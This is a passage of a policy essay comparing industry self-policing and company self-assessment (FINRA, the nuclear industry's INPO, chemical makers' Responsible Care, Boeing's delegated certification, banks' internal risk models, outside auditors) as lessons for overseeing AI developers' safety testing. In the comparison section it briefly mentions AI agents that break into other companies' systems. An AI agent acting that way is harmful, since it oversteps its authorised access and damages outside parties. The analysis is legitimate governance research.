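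In recent years, the main threat to FINRA has come from firms that say it has too much power. In 2019, FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that a FINRA panel barred the firm in 2022 and ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA was exercising government power unconstitutionally. While Alpine was also appealing the panel's decision within FINRA, FINRA began fast-track proceedings to expel it, alleging more than 35,000 violations of an order to stop its misconduct.

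In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not complete such an expulsion before the SEC had reviewed it. FINRA changed its rules to match, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's petition in June 2025. In April 2026, District Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's suit, holding that FINRA is a private body subordinate to the SEC. According to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*, the firm planned to appeal again.

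FINRA still faces other legal challenges, including one from a brokerage owner who never registered with it but whom it ordered to repay investors $130,000. A federal appeals court upheld FINRA's authority over him, but the majority thought he "may well have been entitled" to a jury trial if he had asked for one in time (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). The court declined to rehear the case in July (Bantz, *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*, 2026). In October, a broker whom FINRA had penalised asked the Supreme Court to consider a challenge to FINRA's in-house fines (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026).

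These cases also show how slowly a two-layer system can work. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes a North Carolina broker's dispute over sanctions of just over $70,000. FINRA took four years to investigate and penalise him, the SEC took four more to decide his appeal, and a partial repeat of the process took another two. The Alliance is an advocacy group that wants FINRA's powers curtailed, so it has reason to pick a bad case. A lawyer who represents brokers told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because the SEC reviews a record that FINRA's own procedures produced. A government agency that relied on an AI developer's account of its own tests would face the same difficulty.

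### Nuclear power: inspectors who run other reactors

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 threatened every American company that owned a reactor. Within the year, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). The industry pays for INPO and controls it. In a filing from about 2007, reproduced in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO listed a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents, all from member utilities.

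INPO has a reputation for being strict, even though on this description it resembles the lax members' body in DeMarzo and colleagues' model. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other plants, who know what good operation looks like and where problems are often missed. They watch people work and check equipment and paperwork, and INPO then gives each plant a score from 1 (the best) to 4. Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO's early years, describes how INPO shows the chief executives one another's ratings at a private meeting. An executive whose plant does badly faces peers who know that an accident there could ruin them all.

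The peers have money at stake as well as their reputations. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger and fierce critic of the government's nuclear regulator, argues that this made the plants one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Camacho, more cautiously, says insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

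INPO cannot close a plant, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry, uses INPO as a comparison and notes that it had twice given its assessment of a plant to the NRC. The NRC then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely needs to involve the NRC, because every plant manager knows that INPO could.

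The evidence for INPO's success is partly expert opinion. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The United States has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since INPO began work. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found it had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators gained experience, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

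Nuclear operators also profit from much of what INPO asks them to do. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs a plant about $10 million. The careful maintenance that prevents accidents also keeps the reactor producing electricity to sell. American utilities competed little with each other during INPO's early years, so a company lost little by teaching another how to run its plant.

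INPO does not publish its ratings or inspection reports. This encourages staff to admit mistakes, since the reports will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But people who live near a reactor cannot find out whether the industry rates it among the worst in the country, and independent researchers cannot check whether bad ratings predict trouble or whether INPO has become more generous over time. If INPO overlooked a problem to protect a member, outsiders might not learn of it until after an accident.

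The NRC nevertheless relies on INPO. A former NRC official told Camacho that the agency has in effect delegated to INPO some of its authority over training programmes for operations and maintenance staff. The two organisations jointly wrote the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which the United States submits for review by other countries. Nieh has defended a plan to reduce the NRC's inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If fear of the NRC helped to create that culture, fewer inspections could slowly undo it.

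New companies are a further problem, because INPO membership is voluntary and they have not been through an accident that nearly closed their industry. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. A former NRC official thought newcomers were more likely to see INPO as red tape because they had not experienced its benefits.

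### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed all American chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between companies. Industries tend to adopt environmental codes in this situation. The policy researcher Nash observes that such codes have emerged only where citizens and government think an industry lacks self-control, cannot be trusted or is inherently unsafe.

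The industry's trade association launched its code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For example, a company had to work continually to reduce its waste but chose its own target and method, so it could have complied by using less office paper. Each year the company assessed its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the code.

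King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked, using the reports of toxic chemical releases that federal law had required from factories since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, and included 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated how much pollution to expect from a facility of a given size and type, so that they could compare members with non-members in similar lines of business.

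Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and type were more likely to be members, so membership was a poor sign of a clean company. The dirtier companies may have joined for help with cleaning up, or because membership made them look better.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 standard deviations a year, where a standard deviation measures how widely similar facilities differ. Compared with the years before the programme, non-members' annual rate of pollution reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, so a member could truthfully have advertised great progress during the programme's first years.

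When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. But that method is weak here because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly than nonmembers did, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up members' progress is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed it down.

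Later researchers had more data and tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from the effect of which companies chose to join. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that the programme raised its members' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside it.

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead compared plants with similar characteristics, the estimate was only 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but even the smaller reduction would avert losses of $180 million a year.

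The studies do not settle why one programme would reduce accidents and increase pollution, but the reason may be that companies have more to lose from accidents. An explosion harms the company's own workers and equipment, appears on television and reminds the public of Bhopal, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours, slowly and without much publicity. An industry association therefore has good reason to help its members prevent explosions and less reason to insist that they pollute less. If this explanation is right, an industry's success in preventing accidents that hurt its own members is weak evidence of how it treats everyone else.

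Critics had long urged the industry to bring in outside checks. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a spokesman responded to King and Lenox's findings partly by pointing to new requirements for such checks. From 2005, every member had to be certified by a third party. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

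These studies could have missed a small benefit. The result is probably explained by what the certifiers checked, which was whether a company had a proper management system. A company can have one without reducing its pollution. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists impartial evaluation as only one feature of effective programmes, which also use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members.

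### Four conditions, and how AI developers compare

Four conditions help explain these differences. Self-policing tends to work better when one company's failure hurts the others, so that they want to prevent it, and when someone can punish members that misbehave. It also tends to work better when a public regulator is ready to act if the industry does not, and when outsiders can measure what members do.

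| Industry | Shared damage | Power to punish | Credible public regulator | Measurable conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Strong, and partly written into law | Peer pressure, insurers, referral to the NRC | Yes, the NRC can close a plant | Good: shutdowns, output, inspections |
| Securities brokers | Moderate | Strong: fines and expulsion | Yes, though it sees few cases early | Good: prices and trading records |
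| Chemical makers under Responsible Care | Strong after Bhopal | Expulsion on paper, never used | For pollution law, but not for the code | Good for emissions, which the code did not limit |
| AI developers | Partial | None | Weak and uneven | Poor |

Chemical makers had a shared reputation and good public data on emissions, yet their programme did not cut pollution. Those two conditions are therefore not enough unless someone enforces a standard. The NASD, the securities dealers' self-regulatory body, had real powers and was overseen by the SEC. But dealers influenced how it used those powers, and the SEC stepped in only after outsiders had published the evidence. Three industries are too few to show which condition matters most, and INPO, the nuclear industry's body, also had the advantages of a small membership and limited competition.

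AI developers share some of the damage from one another's failures, as Anthropic acknowledged in its warning to investors. But Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, warns that when the whole industry suffers from a failure, each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. The Price-Anderson Act reduces this temptation for nuclear operators by billing each of them after a major accident. No similar law covers AI. A developer may even gain from a rival's scandal by attracting its customers, whereas a utility could hardly gain customers after an accident at a plant in another state.

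No AI industry body can fine a developer for poor testing or stop a release, and September's White House document is voluntary. Developers would struggle to create these powers on their own. King and Lenox point out that competition law often restricts how far companies can penalise one another, and an agreement among developers to delay a rival's product would look much like an illegal conspiracy. In the Alpine litigation, Judge Howell upheld FINRA's position largely because the SEC can overrule it, so an American AI body with similar powers would probably need a government agency above it. Proposals for such a body differ on which agency that should be.

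Few public regulators can yet credibly threaten to take over supervision from the industry, because most outside checks on AI models are still voluntary or have not begun. The prospect of stricter laws may already influence developers, as it influenced chemical companies. But in DeMarzo and colleagues' model, a threat works when the government is likely to take over if the industry does too little. A government that cannot tell how much testing developers do will struggle to make such a threat.

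Measurement is the hardest condition to meet. The law required every sizeable chemical plant to report the same pollutants each year, which allowed King and Lenox to show that Responsible Care was disappointing. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers publish no comparable figures. Outsiders can count some incidents, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, but not the times a developer stopped testing early or explained away a bad result.

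The small number of leading American developers is an advantage, since their chief executives could easily meet as a group, as those of INPO's members do. However, INPO's difficulty in recruiting reactor startups shows that when new companies enter an industry, a voluntary body can quickly end up covering only part of it. Chinese developers would probably not join an American body. A body that AI companies founded today would have more in common with Responsible Care in the 1990s than with INPO. It might well help its members avoid embarrassing failures, such as agents that break into other companies' systems. It would be less likely to address harms that fall gradually on outsiders, and researchers would have no equivalent of the pollution reports to check whether it did.

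## What happened when regulators relied on Boeing's and banks' own assessments?

American regulators let aircraft manufacturers' employees certify aircraft on the government's behalf, and banking regulators in many countries let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans and trades. In both cases, the assessment takes place inside the company that gains from a favourable answer. This is closer to what AI developers do today than the oversight of brokers and reactors by industry bodies, which are separate from the firms they check. When these assessments failed, investigators could read the company's internal records or compare its forecasts with what later happened.

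### Boeing employees who act for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft may fly in the United States. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which began in 2009, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees, and the FAA authorises them to carry out specified tasks. Boeing pays the members of its unit, but they represent the FAA when they do this work. Boeing's ordinary engineers and factory staff supply the evidence, and the unit decides whether it meets the rules. The FAA audits the unit and can take tasks back. The travel blog View from the Wing notes that the FAA has delegated work in some form since 1956.

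A type certificate approves an aircraft's design, while an airworthiness certificate approves a single finished aircraft after an inspector has checked that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. A careful final inspection will therefore pass a perfectly built copy of a dangerous design. A bad design caused two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and bad factory work caused a panel to blow out of another MAX in flight.

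### How knowledge of the 737 MAX's software got lost

Boeing developed the MAX, an update of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

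In an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee traced what people at Boeing had known and published its findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report but based it on internal emails, test records and interviews.

In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. If they called it a new function, the FAA would want more certification work and pilots might need more training. They decided to present it as part of an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed, and the committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA. Boeing also did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, a label that would have attracted closer scrutiny.

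A Boeing test pilot later took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not report this result to the FAA or airlines, and no rule required it to. In 2016, one of the designated employees asked colleagues what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, as happened in both crashes. The employee did not raise the question with the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to solve the problem.

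Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The day before the Lion Air crash, it activated wrongly on the same aircraft, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out that the crew could stop it with switches that cut power to part of the tail. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, and the next crew never learned how the previous one had stopped MCAS.

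The committee identified four cases in the MAX programme in which designated employees failed to represent the FAA's interests. View from the Wing argues that the main problem was poor disclosure and scrutiny rather than delegation itself, because the FAA's own engineers would probably have accepted Boeing's assumptions. That may be right about the engineers, but part of the designated employees' job was to keep the FAA informed, and some of them knew things that the FAA did not.

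Direct government review would not have fully solved the problem either. The committee found cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. It blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the interests of the firms it supervises.

### Pressure on the designated staff

In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing reported the results of an internal survey of its designated employees. Of those who answered, 39% said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee obtained the survey from a whistleblower. The survey shows that many of the people acting for the regulator felt pressure from their employer, but not how many of their findings were wrong, since a person can feel pressure and still make the right decision. In June 2019 and March 2020, after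 both crashes, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure on these employees, according to Claims Journal (2020).

Government employees reported similar worries. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% said fear of retribution was one reason people did not report them. Moving a job from a company to an agency changes who puts pressure on the employee and may reduce that pressure, but does not remove it.

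FAA managers told the Department of Transportation's inspector general that designated staff were most exposed to pressure at the final inspection, because Boeing can deliver an aircraft as soon as it has the airworthiness certificate. When Boeing's own unit did these inspections, the factory could present an aircraft at any time, and inspectors did not always have enough time to examine it before the delivery date. After the FAA took over the inspections, it made Boeing schedule them in advance. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) reports that this change reduced the potential for pressure. An AI company's evaluators face the same problem if they receive a model only days before an announced launch.

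### What Congress changed, and what the FAA did with it

In 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act bars the FAA from delegating certification work on safety-critical design features to Boeing until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how people will respond to them. This rule addresses the MCAS failure, in which Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly to a fault in a system they had not heard of. The act also requires the FAA to limit manufacturers' interference with their designated staff and to appoint an expert panel to review the ODA system.

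The FAA was slow to deal with interference. In September 2022 it told manufacturers to report allegations of undue pressure, but it did not enforce its demand for details. Boeing began tracking them only after it published a revised manual in June 2023. Before the revision, Boeing took almost six months on average to notify the FAA of an allegation. Afterwards it took no more than a week, but it still left out information the FAA needed to judge the case. Of 34 allegations reviewed by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, the FAA had closed 14, after 335 days on average. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days.

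In February 2024, the expert panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit but that the system "still allows opportunities for retaliation to occur" (quoted in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). The panel also examined Boeing's safety management system, a company-wide process for finding hazards before they cause accidents. Some employees thought it should run alongside the company's existing safety work without disturbing it. DOT OIG also found the system separated from other safety work, because when Boeing recorded a breach of the rules in its factory quality system, the information did not reach the safety management system. The FAA had formally audited the safety management system only once, six months after Boeing introduced it, and had found no breaches.

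### The attempt to return the final inspection

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022. In August 2023, the FAA officials who oversaw Boeing asked their superiors to let Boeing issue the certificates again. The official who drafted the request said the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved.

DOT OIG analysed the 737 inspection data this official supplied and found the opposite trend. From December 2020 to July 2023, the average number of problems per inspection rose by about 0.091 a month, or nearly three extra problems per aircraft over the period. Inspectors may have become stricter, which would raise the count even if the aircraft were no worse. But the data did not show the improvement the official claimed. For the 787, the FAA had done only three inspections before making the request,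 too few to show a trend.

The officials also did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure, because another part of the FAA handled them. When DOT OIG asked for the criteria for returning the work, the FAA said criteria existed but could not produce them.

On 5 January 2024, while the request awaited approval from senior officials, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after take-off. Factory workers had opened the plug to repair damaged rivets and closed it again, and a photograph showed that at least three of its retaining bolts were missing. Boeing's finance chief later acknowledged that the company had for years prioritized moving aircraft through the factory over building them correctly.

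View from the Wing points out that Boeing delivered the aircraft in October 2023, when FAA employees were issuing the certificates. Because the government's inspectors had passed the aircraft, the accident does not show that Boeing's designated inspectors are worse than the government's.

DOT OIG's audit helps explain how earlier checks could miss such mistakes. The FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, far more than its own rules required. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and inspectors chose what to examine based partly on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They rarely visited outside the weekday day shift, and Boeing could reschedule a task without telling them. Boeing had data on which areas and shifts of the 787 factory produced the most work that had to be redone,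 but the inspectors did not ask for it.

The FAA also accepted weak explanations. On at least three occasions, it allowed Boeing to attribute repeated failures at one supplier to "program mindset institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset". Boeing had disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 breaches recorded in three years. Its willingness to report them is welcome, but it also means that the FAA relied on the company for much of its knowledge of these mistakes.

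### Taking turns

The FAA agreed that by 30 September 2025 it would set measurable criteria for returning the work to Boeing. In an undated letter to the Senate, the FAA said it would first make sure Boeing's production system was stable. On 29 September, it began a trial in which Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said a thorough review of Boeing's production quality supported this step, but its announcement gave no criteria.

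In July 2026, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" from the two sets of inspectors over the previous eight months. It returned the task to Boeing from 20 July. The FAA continues to inspect and audit the factory, and says its inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of production. That could help, since the door plug fault arose in the factory and was not caught at the final inspection.

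The trial was a better basis for a decision than the 2023 request. A slow change in the factory's quality would have affected Boeing's weeks and the FAA's weeks about equally. But if Boeing's inspectors had routinely overlooked faults that the FAA's would have caught, Boeing's weeks should have produced noticeably fewer findings.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much such a trial could detect. Suppose each side inspects 200 aircraft and the FAA finds an average of five problems on each. If the counts vary only by chance, and Boeing misses about one problem in eight, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Real aircraft vary more than this, so the trial would be less sensitive. It could still reveal widespread leniency about ordinary faults.

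Comparing the two sets of inspections could reveal very little about rare, serious defects. If one aircraft in 1,000 left the factory with a defect as dangerous as the missing bolts, there would be a 67% chance that none of the 400 aircraft had it. Both sets of inspectors would then look equally good, whether or not either could have found the defect. Even if a few aircraft had it, both might miss it and still report similar results.

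Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing Boeing's inspectors with its own. During those eight months, Boeing's managers had a strong reason to give their inspectors enough time and not interfere with them, and they have less reason now that the comparison is over. The schedule was predictable, so Boeing could have finished the aircraft with the fewest defects in the FAA's weeks. The FAA's inspectors would then have found fewer problems, which would have hidden any leniency by Boeing's inspectors. There is no evidence that Boeing did this, but the FAA could have ruled it out by assigning aircraft to inspectors at random and at the last moment. The FAA did not publish the number of findings, their severity or its definition of "comparable", so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

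Most importantly, the trial tested final inspections rather than design approval, so it doesn't show whether Boeing's designated engineers would now tell the FAA about another MCAS. Most safety evaluation of AI resembles design approval, because every copy of a model is identical and the question is whether the model itself is dangerous. The FAA's good results are therefore weak support for letting AI developers judge their own models. But the trial's method would suit AI better than aircraft. A developer and an outside tester could examine the same model at the same time, without seeing each other's results, and a regulator could then see which dangers each had missed.

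### Banks that calculate their own risk

Most of the money that banks lend is borrowed from depositors and other creditors. A smaller part, called capital, comes mainly from shareholders and absorbs losses first. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, writes international rules that require capital of at least 8% of a bank's assets, with each asset weighted by its risk. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital, because shareholders earn more on each euro they invest when the bank uses more borrowed money.

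Under the simpler version of the rules, regulators set the weights. A loan to a company without a credit rating generally counts in full, so €100 million of such loans requires €8 million of capital. Since the 2004 Basel II agreement, a bank with its supervisor's permission has been able to use its own model to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. The bank puts this estimate into a formula that regulators wrote. The formula calculates the losses expected in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years, and sets the capital to match.

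| Bank's estimate of the chance of default within a year | Capital for €100 million of company loans |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | €5.6 million |
| 1% | €7.4 million |
| 2% | €9.2 million |

These figures assume that the bank loses 45% of a loan when the borrower defaults and that loans last two and a half years. A bank that reports a 0.5% chance of default when the true chance is 1% reduces its required capital by about a quarter. The system's aim was sensible, because a fixed weight treats a solid company and a shaky one alike, which encourages banks to lend to the shaky one at a higher interest rate. Banks also know their borrowers far better than any regulator does.

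In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig tested how the new system worked in Germany, where banks moved to it one group of loans at a time. For a while, the same bank used its own estimates to set capital for some loans and the regulators' weights for others. The economists used confidential data on individual loans to compare the two groups through the same economic conditions, including the financial crisis.

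In the working-paper version of the study, the estimates banks used for regulation understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than the others, although they required less capital. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so they seem to have known that the loans were riskier while giving the regulator a lower estimate. That makes an honest mistake a less likely explanation, even though few people predicted the crisis. Banks that stood to gain more from understating risk also understated it more.

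*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that the same incentive affected how banks reported their trading risk. Each day, a large bank estimates the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 100, a figure known as value at risk. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank has to hold. The economists compared these estimates with the number of days on which losses exceeded them. When a bank's own capital had fallen, so that it had more to gain from a low estimate, its losses exceeded its estimates on significantly more days in the following quarter. The effect was stronger at banks with larger trading businesses and when the whole financial system was under strain. Poor forecasting alone would not explain why the estimates got worse when capital ran short. The economists also studied a jump in the regulators' penalty scale, which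 changes how much a bank gains from understating risk, and the results again suggested that banks were trying to save capital.

### What supervisors did about it

Banking supervisors have used three main defences, and each has a weakness that matters for AI.

Supervisors compare banks' forecasts with outcomes, which is called backtesting. Under the rules in force during the period Begley and colleagues studied, supervisors counted on how many of the past 250 days a bank's trading losses exceeded its estimate. An accurate model should produce two or three such days. Four or fewer brought no penalty. At five, the supervisor raised the multiplier that converted the estimate into required capital from 3 to 3.4, and at ten the multiplier reached 4.

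Even with a year of daily results, this test often gives the wrong result. An accurate model has an 11% chance of producing five or more breaches by chance. When losses exceed a model's estimate twice as often as they should, the model still has a 44% chance of avoiding any penalty. Supervisors could catch more bad models by lowering the number of breaches they allow, but they would also penalize more accurate ones.

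Supervisors also require independent validation, in which people who did not build a model check it before the bank relies on it. These people usually work for the bank, so the value of their checks depends largely on how much authority they have there. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's validators approved a new risk model for a trading unit that had exceeded its risk limit, even though the model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. The U.S. Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the new model halved the unit's reported risk, from $132 million to $66 million, which brought it back under its limit. The unit's trades later lost more than $6 billion.

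Validation can be more effective when supervisors do it themselves, but this requires many staff. In its *Targeted Review of Internal Models*, completed in 2021, the European Central Bank sent teams to examine internal models at 65 large banks. After 200 investigations, it ordered corrections that raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models it reviewed. These banks had their own validators, and supervisors had already approved many of the models. American agencies go further and post examiners permanently inside the largest banks.

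The third defence is a minimum, or floor, that a bank's own models cannot lower. In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed that a bank using its own models must count its risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5% of what the regulators' standard weights would give. If the standard weights require €8 billion of capital, the bank needs at least €5.8 billion, even if its models give €4 billion. The European Union is phasing in the floor between 2025 and 2030. The committee also set minimum values for some of the estimates used in the models, and stopped banks from using their own models for certain assets.

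A capital floor works even if the supervisor never discovers that a model is biased, but it also penalises banks whose models are accurate. A bank whose loans really are very safe has to hold more capital than they need, and may replace them with riskier loans that earn more for the same capital. A bank at the floor also gains nothing from understanding its safest loans better. Regulators accepted these drawbacks because they no longer trusted banks' models enough to rely on them without a limit.

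### When the disaster is too rare to test the forecast

Behn and colleagues could detect the German banks' bias because many companies default every year. Trading desks produce a new result every working day. But the catastrophes that AI developers test for, such as a cyberattack that shuts down critical infrastructure, may never happen, and a single one would do enormous harm.

Suppose a developer claims that each new model has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, when the true chance is one in 100. If it releases ten models over the next year, there is a 90% chance that nothing will happen and the claim will look correct. An observer would need to see 299 releases without a catastrophe to reject the one-in-100 figure with 95% confidence. At ten releases a year, that would take about 30 years, and the models would have changed completely by then.

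Bank supervisors cannot check a forecast of losses in a once-in-a-thousand-years crisis against experience, so they check the default rates that go into it. In 2013, the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to rate the same borrowers, mostly of kinds that rarely default. The banks broadly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. For some banks, the differences were large enough to move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points. Experts can therefore agree on which danger is greater but disagree widely on whether it is acceptable, and capability thresholds for AI depend on judging what is acceptable.

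A regulator could ask AI developers to forecast common events, such as how often users will bypass a model's safeguards in its first three months, and then compare the forecasts with the results. A developer that was repeatedly too optimistic would lose credibility on questions nobody can check. But skill at predicting common problems may not carry over to rare ones. A bank can predict ordinary defaults well and still misjudge a crisis, and the comparable routine findings in the FAA's trial are weak evidence of whether there will be another failure like the door plug blowout.

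The case for floors is therefore stronger in AI than in banking, because a biased forecast is less likely to be discovered in time. For example, regulators could require secure storage and monitoring for misuse for every model above a certain size, whatever its developer's tests found. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra fell short of its "High" level for AI self-improvement, based partly on a test that outsiders could not rerun. That judgment would have mattered less under such a rule.

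A floor has to rest on something the regulator can measure without trusting the developer. For banks, it rests on standard risk weights, which are based on facts such as the type of loan. A floor for AI based on the computing power used in training, the obvious equivalent, would burden some large but harmless models and miss some small but dangerous ones. Developers would also have a reason to build models just below the threshold.

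## Does hiring an outside auditor remove the conflict?

A floor limits the damage that a developer's biased assessment can do, but the developer still makes the assessment. The alternative is an audit, in which someone else checks a company's claims or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. But in most industries, the company chooses its auditor, pays it, decides whether to rehire it and controls much of what it sees. The auditor has a conflict of interest too, because it benefits if the report pleases the company.

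### How lenient auditors win business

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $200,000 a year from a client it expects to keep for five more years. If the client would leave over an unfavourable report, writing one honestly would cost the auditor $1 million. If the authorities detect only one false report in 20, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to make lying unprofitable. Many auditors would be honest anyway, out of conscience or concern for their reputation, but their clients have little reason to reward them for it.

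Competition among auditors can make the conflict worse, because they compete to satisfy the company they are examining. Suppose each auditor independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly approving a dangerous product. If the company can try one auditor after another and publish only the first favourable report, its chance of approval rises to 41% with five auditors and 65% with ten, even if every auditor is honest. Lenient auditors will also get more repeat business, so strict ones will have to relax their standards or lose business.

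*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of audits in other industries and their lessons for AI, describes this conflict in car emissions testing. Car owners who can choose a testing station tend to pick a lenient one, and they are less likely to return to a station that has failed their car. Stations with more opportunities to sell owners other services also pass more cars that do not meet the standard.

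Some early audits of AI products gave the client even more control. Pymetrics, which sold hiring software, helped frame the questions its auditors asked. HireVue, another seller of hiring software, controlled the scope of its audit, handled communication about the results, and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the report. Raji and colleagues warn that when a company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences, the audit may be no different from a self-assessment.

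### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from audits of polluting factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of these factories to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. A court designed the system with several safeguards, including a limit of three years in a row for an audit firm at the same plant. The regulator could also withdraw the certification of an auditor that filed inaccurate reports, but each plant still hired and paid its own auditor.

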